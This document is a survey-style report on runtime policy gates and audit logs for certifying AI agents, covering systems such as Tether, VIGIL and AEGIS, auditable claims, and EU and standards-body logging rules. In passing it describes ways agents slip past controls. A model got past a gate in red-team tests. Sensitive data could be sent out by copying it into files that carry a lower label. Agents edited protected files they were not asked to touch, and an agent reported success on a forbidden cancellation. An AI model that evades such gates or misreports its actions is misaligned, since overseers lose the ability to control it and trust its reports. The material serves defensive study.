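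The system is useful to an outsider because Kahani and colleagues wrote the same policy three times. One version is the gate that does the blocking inside the agent's loop. Another is a file in Rego, a widely used policy language, which an auditor can run on stored traces with standard software. The third is a set of logical formulas for an independent checking tool. Kahani and colleagues report that all three gave the same verdict on every event of every trace, which is good evidence that the gate enforces the policy as written.

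The gate applies exact rules to estimated inputs, because software has to infer from free text which categories of personal data a message contains. In tests by Kahani and colleagues, no attack succeeded when classification was perfect. When they corrupted 10 per cent of the classifications, up to 12 per cent of attacks succeeded and the gate wrongly blocked up to 16 per cent of legitimate activity. A certifier who read only the Rego file would miss the classifier, which is the part of the system most likely to fail.

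Li and colleagues try to automate the writing of rules. Vendors now package agent capabilities as "skills", bundles of instructions and tools with written conditions of use. *VIGIL* translates these conditions into formal rules and checks each proposed call against everything the agent has done so far. One rule requires the agent to validate an intermediate result before a later step uses it. If the agent skipped the validation, each call would still look normal on its own. On 152 labelled runs the system caught 95.8 per cent of violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. On 216 runs of real skill bundles it found 34 confirmed violations, including a defect in NVIDIA's skill specifications that the company acknowledged. These are good results for a detector, but the system missed about one violation in 24 on the labelled runs, so a certifier could not say that it makes violations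 impossible.

### Asking for evidence before each action

The gates described so far allow any action that doesn't violate a rule. In *No Certificate, No Execution*, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) propose the opposite default, blocking each consequential action until the agent has submitted evidence that the action is permissible.

The scheme has three roles. The generator, which is the agent's model, proposes a trace, a structured record of the steps it intends to take and the sources, approvals, credentials and calculations that support them. A separate checker, called a Permissibility Machine, compares the trace with the policy and either issues a certificate, rejects the trace or escalates it to a person or a stronger checker. The executor carries out only certified traces. Each certificate is a bundle of machine-checkable evidence for one proposed trace, so it covers much less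 than a certification body's statement about a product.

The checker has to evaluate the whole trace because steps that are each permitted can together violate a policy. Suppose a privacy policy allows at most five queries to a protected database within a set period, and an agent makes six. Each query would pass if checked alone, so the checker needs a record of the previous five to catch the violation.

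Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove that every trace the executor carries out is permissible. The proof takes two lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions that the checker never certifies an impermissible trace and that the executor never acts without a certificate. They extend the result to what really happened by also assuming that the executor halts or reverses course if the actual run departs from the proposal. For a real system, most of the problem is establishing that these conditions hold.

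Their measures of how well a checker performs are more useful in practice. Let g be the share of proposals that are impermissible, m the share that are permissible but fail to get a certificate, and u the share that are impermissible but get one. The share that goes ahead is then

y = 1 − g − m + u

If a vendor quotes only the share of proposals its checker lets through, a buyer cannot judge safety, because the error that matters most, admitting impermissible proposals, raises that share. For example, if 10 of 100 proposals are impermissible, a checker that rejects all 10 and wrongly holds back 15 others lets 75 through. If it still holds back those 15 but admits two of the impermissible proposals, it lets 77 through, and 2 of the 77 executed runs, or 2.6 per cent, break the policy.

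The checker can require more evidence for some actions than for others. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose six tiers, from actions with no outside effect, which need only a log entry, to systemic actions, which need review by outsiders or a regulator. Emailing client papers would probably fall in one of the upper tiers. Their system also sensibly ties each approval to the exact action proposed and a time limit, so an approval for an email lapses if the agent then changes the recipient.

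An agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last cannot submit its whole run in advance. For long tasks, the scheme proposed by Liu Yanglet and colleagues therefore certifies one stretch at a time, before each irreversible action. It resembles the gate Kaptein and colleagues describe, except that missing evidence stops the action. Liu Yanglet and colleagues offer a framework and a research agenda but no working system, and they acknowledge that the scheme will certify harmful behaviour if the policy is harmful or badly specified.

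### Tether, a gate with machine-checked proofs

Checking a tool call works well when the call shows what it will do, as an email call does by naming its recipient. But coding agents mostly act through a command line, where one short command can start a script that changes files or contacts other computers. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that confining the processes covers routes that checks on tool calls may miss.

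*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google or Google DeepMind, takes that approach. Tether runs each proposed command in a disposable layer on top of the file system and holds any outgoing network request at a proxy. It records what the command asks the operating system to do, translates the record into a vocabulary of eleven actions, such as read, copy and upload, and checks those actions against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

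In the worked example, a company's inventory file is labeled Sensitive and every other file is labeled Public. The policy allows only Public files to be uploaded to an outside site. The agent proposes three commands.

1. It uploads a status report. The report is Public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. It copies the inventory over the report. No rule forbids copying, so Tether allows this too, but the report now takes on the label Sensitive.
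3. It repeats the first command exactly. Tether denies it.

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command could not treat them differently. The labels distinguish them by recording the sensitivity of what the agent has already read. From lowest to highest, the labels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and when data from two sources mix, the result takes the higher label. When the agent reads a file, its working memory takes on the file's label, and anything it writes afterwards inherits that label, so a paraphrase of the inventory would be labelled Sensitive, like the original.

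A strict version of the policy would stop the document agent from doing its job, which is to read confidential papers and email a summary of them. The firm could put the lawyer's mail server on a list of approved destinations, as Tether's policy language allows, but then the agent could also send the whole folder there. Or the firm could add an action that lowers a label once a person has approved the text. Sistla and colleagues left such actions out because their experiments did not need them, but they expect that adding them would be easy.

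The policy language is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Some of the proofs are about the language itself, and show, for instance, that adding a permissive rule can never cancel a denial and that a denied action leaves every label unchanged. Others establish seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy used in the experiments. One is that if a run starts with nothing Secret in the agent's working memory, nothing Secret ever enters that memory.

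That guarantee holds because only two of the eleven actions, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, can raise the label on working memory, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. Any data they bring in is therefore Sensitive or lower. Working memory takes the higher of its current label and the label of the incoming data, so if it starts at Sensitive or lower, it stays there for a run of any length. A language model drafted the proofs, but Lean checks each step, so their correctness does not depend on the model.

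Unlike any amount of testing, this result covers every sequence of actions, including those of a hostile model that has been given the full policy.

The guarantee covers Tether's eleven abstract actions, however, whereas an agent acts on a real computer. Sistla and colleagues assume that the operating system's kernel, the tool that traces commands, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions and Lean all work correctly. They tested the translation by generating chains of file operations with known data flows and comparing Tether's verdicts with the correct ones. They also had a model try to get past the gate on ten tasks. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time against an early version and never against the third, after the team had fixed the gaps that the tests exposed. Those gaps were in the tracing, which the Lean proofs do not cover.

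A certificate for a Tether installation could say that, under a numbered policy, no run can send Secret data to an outside host if those components work and people have labelled the files correctly. The certifier would spend most of the audit checking these two conditions. The prototype decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in the experiments, so a real deployment would need another trusted component to decrypt real traffic.

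For the main experiment, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software work, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks. It also stopped 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3 per cent) on MonitoringBenchHonest and 69 of 1,372 (5.0 per cent) on LinuxArena. In 50 of those 74 cases the agent had edited a protected file when the task had not asked it to, and in 7 it had contacted an undeclared host. Sistla and colleagues think it right to flag both, which is reasonable, since a run the benchmark labels harmless can still violate the policy. The other 17 are harder to justify. A search across the whole disk opens every file, including Secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

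The in-scope runs exclude those that Sistla and colleagues could not replay faithfully and those that involved background processes or databases, which Tether does not yet model. They say a stricter policy that detects those operations, and either blocks them or asks the user, would intercept another 36.3 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5 per cent of LinuxArena runs. Catching a further 28.2 and 22.1 per cent, respectively, would require reading and understanding the content, for example to notice a malicious change to code that the agent had permission to edit. No formal gate can do this, and there are other rules that no monitor watching a single run can enforce.

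The team also refined the policy by running it against benchmark traces and adjusting rules that blocked too much, so error rates may well be higher on unfamiliar tasks.

Tether still caught more attacks than a model-based gate. Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a language model reviews proposed commands, caught 91.6 per cent of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7 per cent of harmless runs. Giving it Tether's rules cut the false alarms to 3.5 per cent, but it then caught only 89.2 per cent of attacks. On LinuxArena alone, Auto Mode with the rules missed 2 of 145 attacks and stopped 1.7 per cent of harmless runs, about a third of Tether's rate. But its decision on the same run could change from one attempt to the next, which makes it hard to certify. A firm could use both, with Tether enforcing rules about where data may go and a model judging content.

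### What enforcement costs

Gates that check individual calls seem to add little delay. The gate in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) inspects each tool call's arguments before the tool runs. Nian and colleagues report that it works with 14 agent frameworks, blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 23.1 milliseconds. A call to a language model usually takes far longer. Tether's tracing adds much more overhead and slowed the experiments, though Sistla and colleagues expect faster tracing tools to help.

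False alarms are a bigger problem. AEGIS wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. This isn't directly comparable with Tether's 4.7 per cent across both benchmarks, because the AEGIS figure is per call and Tether's is per run. At the AEGIS rate, a run of 50 harmless calls would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one wrong block if errors were independent. Because real attacks are rare, most blocks will be mistakes even with a good gate. At Tether's rate, a firm with one attack in every thousand runs would stop the attack and about 47 harmless runs. Nian and colleagues present the AEGIS figures as evidence that checking actions beforehand is feasible, but say that one such layer does not solve agent safety.

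Asking a person each time is a worse burden. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a different system with a similar name, measures it using 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding sessions. A rule that asks before every change would have interrupted someone 14,974 times, or about 288 times a session. A list of pre-approved commands and locations cuts the share of calls needing approval from 53 to 29 per cent. Letting the agent work freely in an isolated copy and asking only before changes become permanent cuts it to 5 per cent. Aegis OS also uses approvals that cover a defined scope of actions, which reduces the share to 1.1 per cent, or about six calls a session. People might actually read that few requests, so on these figures the way to make approval meaningful is to isolate the agent well enough that it seldom has to ask.

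Enforcement can also make an agent better at its job. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested a customer service agent for a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's written policy forbids. With an inexpensive model, gpt-4o-mini, 78 per cent of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message. For example, the agent might cancel a non-refundable booking and report success.

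Reddy and colleagues added four small gates, each of which checks a proposed change against the database and one rule. Success over 250 runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with 750 fresh runs gave almost the same gain. Most of the improvement came on the 26 of 50 tasks where a gate blocked something. The share of tasks on which the agent would succeed five times out of five rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but that test was not repeated, and the uncertainty range for the gain starts just above zero. Both models are now well behind the best commercially available models. The gates helped because the tools checked nothing. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, the gates made no clear difference, and a coding error in one gate blocked valid retries.

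The gates' blocks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while the baggage allowance gate blocked 42, only 2 of them correctly. Both gates are short, deterministic code that a certifier could read in a few minutes, so certifiers need to test rules against real cases as well as read them. Reddy and colleagues also set each gate to let requests through if it crashed. That is a fair choice for an experiment on task success, but in a certified system a crash would disable the constraint, so an auditor should check for that setting early.

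Writing the policy may take the most work. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took around five years to develop. They used a language model to write their own policy faster, but it still ended up with 24 rules and many exceptions.

### What official guidance asks for

Government advice on agents has moved towards such controls but is cautious about relying on them. The main text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May.

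It warns that permissions set once at the start often don't account for the context in which an agent later uses them, which supports the argument for checking each action. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a third-party component of a customer support agent. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions made at start-up, the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a new check for each request. In another, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker gains all of that access through one low-risk tool, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions are recorded under a trusted agent's identity.

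The agencies want strict limits on what each agent can reach, and the summary from ASD's ACSC (2026) adds continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the guidance keeps human approval for high-impact actions. In July, ASD (2026) listed live monitoring, alerts, logging and a way to halt an agent among measures firms might take. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice reprinted by New Business, recommends starting small and planning for misuse and loss of control.

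The agencies still advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude the document agent, since it handles a law client's papers. They also describe the relevant standards as immature, so a certifier assessing a gate today would have few settled criteria to apply. The law firm alert *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites the AI Agent Standards Initiative of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as one reason for organisations to expect stricter compliance demands, and advises them to start documenting how they have reduced their risks.

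## Certifying from the record of what the agent did

A certifier can learn which emails the mail gateway will refuse by reading its code and its approved list. But the certifier needs records made at the time to determine whether the gateway ran throughout March, whether somebody added an address to the list halfway through the month, and whether a person approved the emails that went out.

An audit of the operator's procedures covers how the firm intends to work, and trial runs cover what the agent did during testing. Zhao argues that only the record of a run shows what an agent did, whereas its configuration can show what it could do.

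Records of real runs also capture conditions that a certifier would struggle to specify beforehand, such as the customer's settings, the documents that strangers sent, and the backup model that took over after a failure. They can expose faults in the gates too, as the count of mistaken blocks by the airline's baggage gate did. A buyer that cannot put a gate in front of a hosted agent may have no evidence other than the logs.

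Nian and colleagues argue that agents need auditing even when a gate blocks bad actions. The actions the gate allows still need a trace, and if a person overrides it, an auditor needs to know who it was. They also argue that better-behaved models would still need auditing, because a perfectly aligned model in a poorly instrumented system would leave no evidence of what it had done.

The drawback of certifying from logs is that auditors find problems late. If an agent sends an email it shouldn't have, the recipient may already have read it by the time an auditor reads the log. A certificate based on these records covers a past period, as a SOC 2 Type II report does.

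### What a log needs to contain

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach about a single action, and write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

In the verdict, s is the action, c the circumstances in which the agent took it, ν the finding (comply or violate), r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the protection on the supporting record. Each part of the verdict corresponds to a property of the log, and the five properties are called the dimensions of auditability.

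Action recoverability concerns whether the log shows what happened. Its two measures are the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields preserved for each action. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Lifecycle coverage concerns whether a log records the steps around an action. Suppose a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email, but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email and that the agent rewrote it and got a person's approval. From the two recorded steps, an auditor could not tell whether the first email went through or the agent kept trying until one did. Existing tools most often leave out retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents.

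This dimension is awkward to measure, because a log with no approval in it looks the same whether nobody approved the email or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems could write a marker when they enter and leave each phase, but they treat the problem as open.

Policy checkability means that one can decide mechanically, from the log, whether the agent complied. It applies only to "structural" policies, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify the customer depends on the meaning of the text, so it falls outside the framework. For the document agent, a log could therefore show who approved an email but probably not whether the summary was accurate.

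Responsibility attribution matters most when agents delegate. In one example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which picks a third-party skill, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log records only B's call to the service, the auditor can see who carried out the action but not who started it or how the skill was involved. The measures of attribution are the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility and the average length of the chains an auditor can recover.

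Evidence integrity, the protection against later changes, has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can alter an entry undetected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder its entries. At level 2, a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does, ties each entry to the one before it. Level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Even a signed log may omit events, so auditors still have to trust the log's writer to record everything.

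The five dimensions depend on one another. Without integrity, the other four rely on records that somebody may have changed, and a policy check can only use the actions and phases in the log. Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier approaches, including safety benchmarks, runtime gates, monitoring tools and audit frameworks, and judged that none covered all five.

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five dimensions, but this follows partly from how they define the verdict. An auditor who has to establish only whether the March emails complied could do so without tracing who was responsible for each one. Certifying an agent as "auditable" is also difficult in practice, because the definition requires seven of the measures to meet thresholds that suit the deployment, and the paper gives no guidance on setting them. Two certifiers could reasonably disagree about the same log.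 Nian and colleagues also have not yet carried out an audit that measures all five dimensions on one deployed system.

### One missing field

Their most useful result for a certifier concerns the log's schema, meaning the list of fields that each entry can hold. Let π be a structural policy, F the set of fields that a decision about π requires, and L the log. If some field in F is missing from every recorded step that could help to decide π, then

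π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means that the log cannot decide the question either way.

Suppose the firm's policy allows the document agent to email only the client's lawyer, but the log has no field for the recipient. An auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the policy, however many entries it has. The missing field also makes it impossible to check any other rule about recipients, including approved lists, information barriers between departments and bans on contacting the press. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not deep. It follows almost directly from the meaning of a required field.

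Whether a log needs a particular field can depend on the case. Suppose a rule requires an email to have both an approved recipient and a person's approval. If a complete log shows that nobody approved the email, the agent broke the rule whoever the recipient was, so the recipient field was not strictly necessary. Another record may also supply a field missing from the agent's log. Here, a mail gateway's delivery log would supply the recipient.

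Even so, the result gives certifiers an easy test they can do before the agent has run. They can list the firm's rules, write down the fields each one needs, and compare them with the schema. If a field is missing, the firm can add it then with a small software change, but nobody can add it later to entries already recorded without it.

### From a statement to an auditable claim

Firms usually make claims about all of an agent's actions, and Zhao extends the framework from single actions to claims of that kind. A claim is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

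- the policy, with its version number
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that a genuine action in scope broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

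Zhao also borrows the distinction that auditing standards make between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the record includes every event). Verifying a claim that a person approves every email requires both.

In the worked example, the document agent's operator states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a grant, which is a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues, must cover each such email. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. Permissions that the agent obtained on its own behalf do not count.

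Three records can be used to check the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server records the grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. Different teams export the last two, and neither the agent nor the people who run it can alter them.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and covers a single month. It also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Zhao defends this against the objection that a person should approve each email separately, arguing that constant requests can lead people to approve without thinking and that an auditor can still check a grant for a defined batch. The interruption counts in *Aegis OS* support this argument.

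### The March claim in five states

Zhao takes the claim through five states of the evidence, A to E, with records constructed for teaching.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the email tool write to any domain, although the agent's job involves one outside lawyer. This is worth reporting as a finding about the configuration. The auditor cannot decide the claim about March, because the configuration does not record which emails the agent sent.

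State B adds the three records for one email. The agent's log refers to a grant. The authorisation server's record shows that a user, Alvarez, approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and the hash it computed itself matches. The auditor can therefore confirm that this email met P-7 without relying on the agent's log alone. To certify the whole claim, the auditor still needs a match for every other delivery in March.

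In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March. Its log contains a confirmation from Alvarez's account in the chat interface but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway shows the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. The email therefore violated P-7, which makes the claim for the whole month false.

In state D, the agent's log records no grant for an email and lacks the identifier that would link the email to the other records. The server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. The verdict is undecidable rather than a violation, because a grant may have existed. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

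In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every check passes. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the auditor cannot say that the agent broke the policy until something identifies the sender. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message.

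State C alone therefore makes the verdict on the March claim "contradicted". Without that email, the claim would have been undecidable. One well-documented violation is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting one requires evidence that the records cover every action in scope. Zhao backs this requirement with proofs about logs from which the agent can omit entries.

The firm could fairly complain about state C, because it had said that a person approves every external email, and its log contains a confirmation from a person's account. P-7 requires more than the public statement did because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so a faulty or manipulated agent could have produced it without anyone clicking anything. AIMS is a September 2026 working draft on agent authorisation from the IETF, which develops internet standards. Zhao quotes its statement that such confirmations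 "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A buyer should ask which kind of approval a vendor means. Neither kind shows what Alvarez understood, and the verdict does not settle who is legally responsible.

The decision rule also ignores the number of violations. One unapproved email among ten thousand contradicts the claim just as a thousand would, whereas a SOC 2 auditor would report how many exceptions the sample contained. The definition of an auditable claim allows a firm to claim a rate instead, such as approval for at least 99.9 per cent of emails, with a matching decision rule. That would be more honest for most firms and more informative for buyers.

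The undecidable verdict gives the firm an incentive to lose logs, since it does worse in state C, where the server's log survived, than in state D, where the log vanished. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the record can't settle a claim. For certification, it seems fairly clear that the vendor should. An issuer should certify only claims the record supports, so a vendor that loses its logs also loses the certificate. A regulator that has to prove a violation is in a harder position when logs are missing.

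### Six common claims

Zhao applies the same method to six claims that operators often make.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run records for the model, tool definitions and each control, matched with the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
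| "Every external action is logged." | Each action with its arguments, matched in both directions with a record that the agent does not write | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A prior grant, approved by a person, that covers each action and its arguments | What the approver understood |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The text and version of P, applied to the evidence for the two claims above | Rules that depend on meaning |
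| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a second record | Events that no second record covers, and proof that tampering is impossible |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The version tested, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a repeatable rerun | Performance in a new deployment |

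A gap in the available templates complicates the claim about documentation, which sounds the easiest to certify. NIST's draft documentation guidance covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so a firm that follows it has no defined place to record which approval gate was in force.

Over-privilege means having more permissions than the task needs. Zhao illustrates the evidence for the last claim with CatchBench, the same group's benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Methods are scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A set of five rules based on published security guidance scores 0.654 overall, compared with 0.601 for a rule that flags every configuration.

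The overall score is 0.654, but scores on the six sources range from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of them flagging everything works slightly better than the five rules. On another source, a rule that looks only at the order of the declarations gets a perfect score, so results there reflect how the data was assembled. A vendor could truthfully quote only the overall score, but that would give the buyer almost no useful information.

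No one has yet tested how well the method of auditable claims works when auditors use it. Zhao proposes a trial that would plant known violations in complete records, then delete fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is correct. For now, the case for the method rests on its logic and its resemblance to established audit practice.

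### How ready existing agents are

Nian and colleagues studied current practice by using Agent Audit, their tool for inspecting code without running it, on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The tool reported 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 per cent of the findings concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it.

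These findings are at best a proxy for auditability, because the scan looked for security weaknesses and did not examine any execution logs. A tool that runs any command the model sends may still log each command accurately, and a carefully secured tool may log nothing. Security and auditability are therefore less closely connected than Nian and colleagues suggest. They argue that a system with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. The total also includes many findings in which the scanner had less confidence, and the sample contains no commercial products, where auditability probably matters most. The scan gives some reason to doubt that these projects took much care over their records, but the total of 617 does not measure how many would fail an audit.

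The AEGIS gate is better evidence that good records are feasible. Besides blocking tool calls, it records each call's name, full arguments, output and time, and the gate's decision. It stores blocks, pending requests and approvals as separate events, and it signs and chains the entries. An auditor could therefore find a blocked first attempt that a simpler log would omit. The record identifies the immediate caller but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

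A firm that installs such a gate gets much of the log as a by-product. Nian and colleagues propose that vendors also publish an Auditability Card, on which they answer one question about each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A buyer could compare the cards before signing a contract, but the answers would come from the vendors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

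The EU's AI Act requires some operators to keep logs but does not specify most of what the logs must contain. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. High-risk systems are those put to uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and those in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I.

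The logging duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to its preamble, late technical standards and other delays have made compliance more burdensome than expected. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For agents already in use, coverage will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model or an extra tool as a significant change.

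*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says the logs should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Because there is no similar list for agents, a provider could comply without deciding whether to log an email's recipient, although the schema result shows that this choice matters.

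Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the matching log-keeping duty on providers, which matters for hosted agents whose logs stay with the vendor.

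Six months is short for an audit, because an auditor who examined a full year could find that the firm had lawfully deleted the first half, unless the system's purpose called for longer retention. Read literally, the duty covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. It need not extend to a mail gateway or an authorisation server that the firm runs separately, whose records decided the March claim. The Act may not reach the document agent at all, since summarising papers and emailing them is not obviously a high-risk use.

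### Draft standards for AI logs

Standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption takes effect only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and cited it in the Official Journal.

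Two standards on logging are in preparation. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation, and the European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to Article 12. The entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model for AI systems in general.

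Neither standard was finished when last reported. Zhao found ISO/IEC 24970 at the final-draft stage, where it had entered a new step on 28 August 2026, and prEN 18229-1 "under approval" on 29 September. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the AI Act's standards available by the last quarter of 2026. However, the catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, which dates from the draft's public enquiry in May 2026, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. The Commission's review would still have to follow, leaving little time for a citation before the first duties apply in December 2027.

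The May draft of prEN 18229-1 contains ideas that would help an auditor of agents. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from its logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. It counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a missing approval could be something to log. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months.

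But the provider decides what level of traceability suits the system's purpose. The draft's introductory examples of events are changes in sensor readings, computing load, accuracy, security status and data quality; none is a tool call or an approval. "Intended purpose" is also a much looser criterion than P-7, because the document agent could email every summary without approval and still be within its purpose.

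These texts also define "integrity" differently. CEN adopts an existing definition, "accuracy and completeness". Nian and colleagues use the word to mean protection against modification, so a log with missing entries can still have perfect integrity in their sense. A vendor could meet the narrower definition and let buyers assume the broader one.

### Drafts on authorisation and audit, and FINRA's report

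The IETF's work deals more directly with agents. AIMS, the draft that distinguishes a confirmation from a grant, requires audit records that reveal tampering and contain at least seven specified fields. Zhao points out that these fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor could not tell from a log with only these fields whether the document agent had written only to approved addresses. AIMS also leaves each deployment to define its own policies and criteria for compliance. As a working draft, it creates no legal duty.

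Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a design closer to Zhao's three records. The user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent records its decisions and delegations, and the service that carries out the action records the request as it arrived. A shared identifier links these records. The four record types cover interactions, actions, delegations and changes in authorisation over time.

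In that scheme, the mail service would supply the record of the email, whatever the agent reported. Delegation records would supply much of what an auditor needs to attribute responsibility, and the authorisation history would show which permissions were in force when the agent acted. The architecture also separates the recorder from the agent, on the ground that an agent's own account cannot settle a dispute with a third party. The agent's host may do the recording if a separate log service registers the entries. This was an individual proposal by two authors, set to expire on 19 November 2026 unless they renewed it.

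In American finance, the pressure comes from supervisors. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) say that the report addresses, for the first time, supervision, record-keeping, testing and monitoring for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. They conclude that a firm must be able to show that an agent acted under approved authority, that its records are complete, and that an examiner can reconstruct the chain of events. This is their interpretation, and it goes further than the considerations they attribute to FINRA. Both work at a company, AlphaBitCore, and their paper proposes a technical way to meet these demands.

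The proposed certificate covers a single run, and software issues it only if the run's record passes five checks. The run must have begun under a valid authorisation, and a gate must have approved every action with an outside effect. Nothing may have taken effect after a refusal. The sequence of entries must be intact, and the recorded inputs, tool definitions and policy must match those the record declares. In one example, an agent with permission to look up share prices tries to place an order, and the gate refuses. If the record then shows a trade on that branch of the run, the check fails and the software issues no certificate.

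A prototype on one machine added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run, so the added time is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the guarantee holds only if every outside effect enters the record, and the certificate alone cannot establish that. A firm could hold a valid certificate for each of a thousand runs in March and still fail Zhao's test if the agent had made one more run without a certificate.

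None of these texts specifies which records an operator would need to settle a particular claim about its agent. Zhao suggests three additions to fill this gap: version numbers for controls such as approval gates, approvals tied to the exact arguments of an action, and a named second recorder, such as a gateway, for each class of consequential action, whose record the firm routinely compares with the agent's log. The third would probably help most with the document agent, since comparison with other records revealed both the violation in state C and the unexplained email in state E.

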